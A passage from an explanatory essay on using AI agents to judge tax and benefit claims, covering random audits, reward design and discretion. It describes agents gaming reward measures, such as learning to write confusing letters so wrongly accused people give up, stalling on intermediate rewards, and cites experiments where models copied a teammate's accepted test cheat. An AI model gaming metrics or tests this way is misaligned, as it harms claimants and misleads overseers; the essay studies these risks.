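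To find the missing 160, the agency could have independent reviewers read all the original documents in a random sample of refusals. A sample of 400 from the example's 6,160 refusals would contain about ten wrongful ones. This is the same remedy as random audits of cases that a scoring model skips, except that it must cover the evidence in each file as well as the choice of files. Vaid similarly suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

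An AI agent that takes actions poses a risk that a fixed scoring model doesn't, because its actions can affect the results it is rewarded for. A scoring model can learn to exploit a flaw in its training label, as Chicago's restaurant model did when it relied on which inspector made the visit, but the deployed model couldn't make an inspector stricter. An agent that writes letters can affect whether people reply. In the earlier example of benefit debts, recorded success rose when fewer wrongly accused people cleared themselves. An agent rewarded for recorded success could therefore learn by trial and error to write confusing letters, even if nobody had asked for them.

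Rewarding intermediate steps doesn't necessarily help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which even a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage leads the system to stay there and never finish the task. An agent that earned a small reward for each document it obtained might keep requesting documents while the refund stayed frozen.

Most deployed models don't learn from each case, which limits this kind of search. But an office can search this way without meaning to. If it tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one that closes the most cases, it may select the one that produces the most confusing letters. There is no public evidence that the IRS rewards or chooses its agent this way, and the tasks Clifford described are mostly clerical.

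### Applying the purpose instead of a formula

An agent can also consider things that a score can't represent. The IRS's Kidlink records can't confirm that a child lives with a grandfather, but a language model could read a school letter that does. It could also see from an Australian student's payslips that the student had earned the money in the summer and owed nothing. More capable models should make fewer mistakes reading such documents, so there is a serious argument for telling an agent the agency's purpose and letting it judge each case by that purpose.

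The best support for this in Vaid's experiments comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A fraud score can't report that its label is wrong. An agent that told Australian officials that annual income can't establish what someone earned in a fortnight would have been useful, although officials there had already ignored lawyers' objections.

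However, this result covers one model on one kind of task, and the instructions stated the rule explicitly. Under the same conditions, a single accepted cheat raised cheating by another recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, from 17% to 58%. Vaid also cites a study from the same year in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An agency therefore can't infer a model's good judgment from who made it or from its general ability.

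Boston's experience with restaurant inspections is another reason to be cautious about giving AI agents discretion. Inspectors there could consider factors the algorithms left out, but their overrides didn't improve outcomes. Discretion also makes it harder to treat similar cases the same way, since an agent might be more easily persuaded by a well-written letter than by a clumsy one with the same facts. Dishonest claimants could learn which explanations work, much as Chile's fish sellers learned how inspectors searched.

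A law's purpose may also be too vague to apply. If the law doesn't settle how much revenue justifies burdening an honest taxpayer, an agent told to promote voluntary compliance has to decide case by case. Those decisions would be harder to inspect than the weights in a formula. Where the law itself is harsh, as it was for Dutch parents with small gaps in their records, an agent that followed it faithfully would also treat people harshly.

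No agency seems to have published a trial that tests whether an agent or a fixed formula makes more accurate judgments. The IRS could run one on returns from its random audits, giving the formula, the agent and experienced examiners the same original documents. It could add files with valid claims whose refusal would improve the agency's usual measure. If the agent handled 300 such files without a wrongful refusal, the IRS could be fairly confident that the agent's wrongful refusal rate on such files was below 1%.
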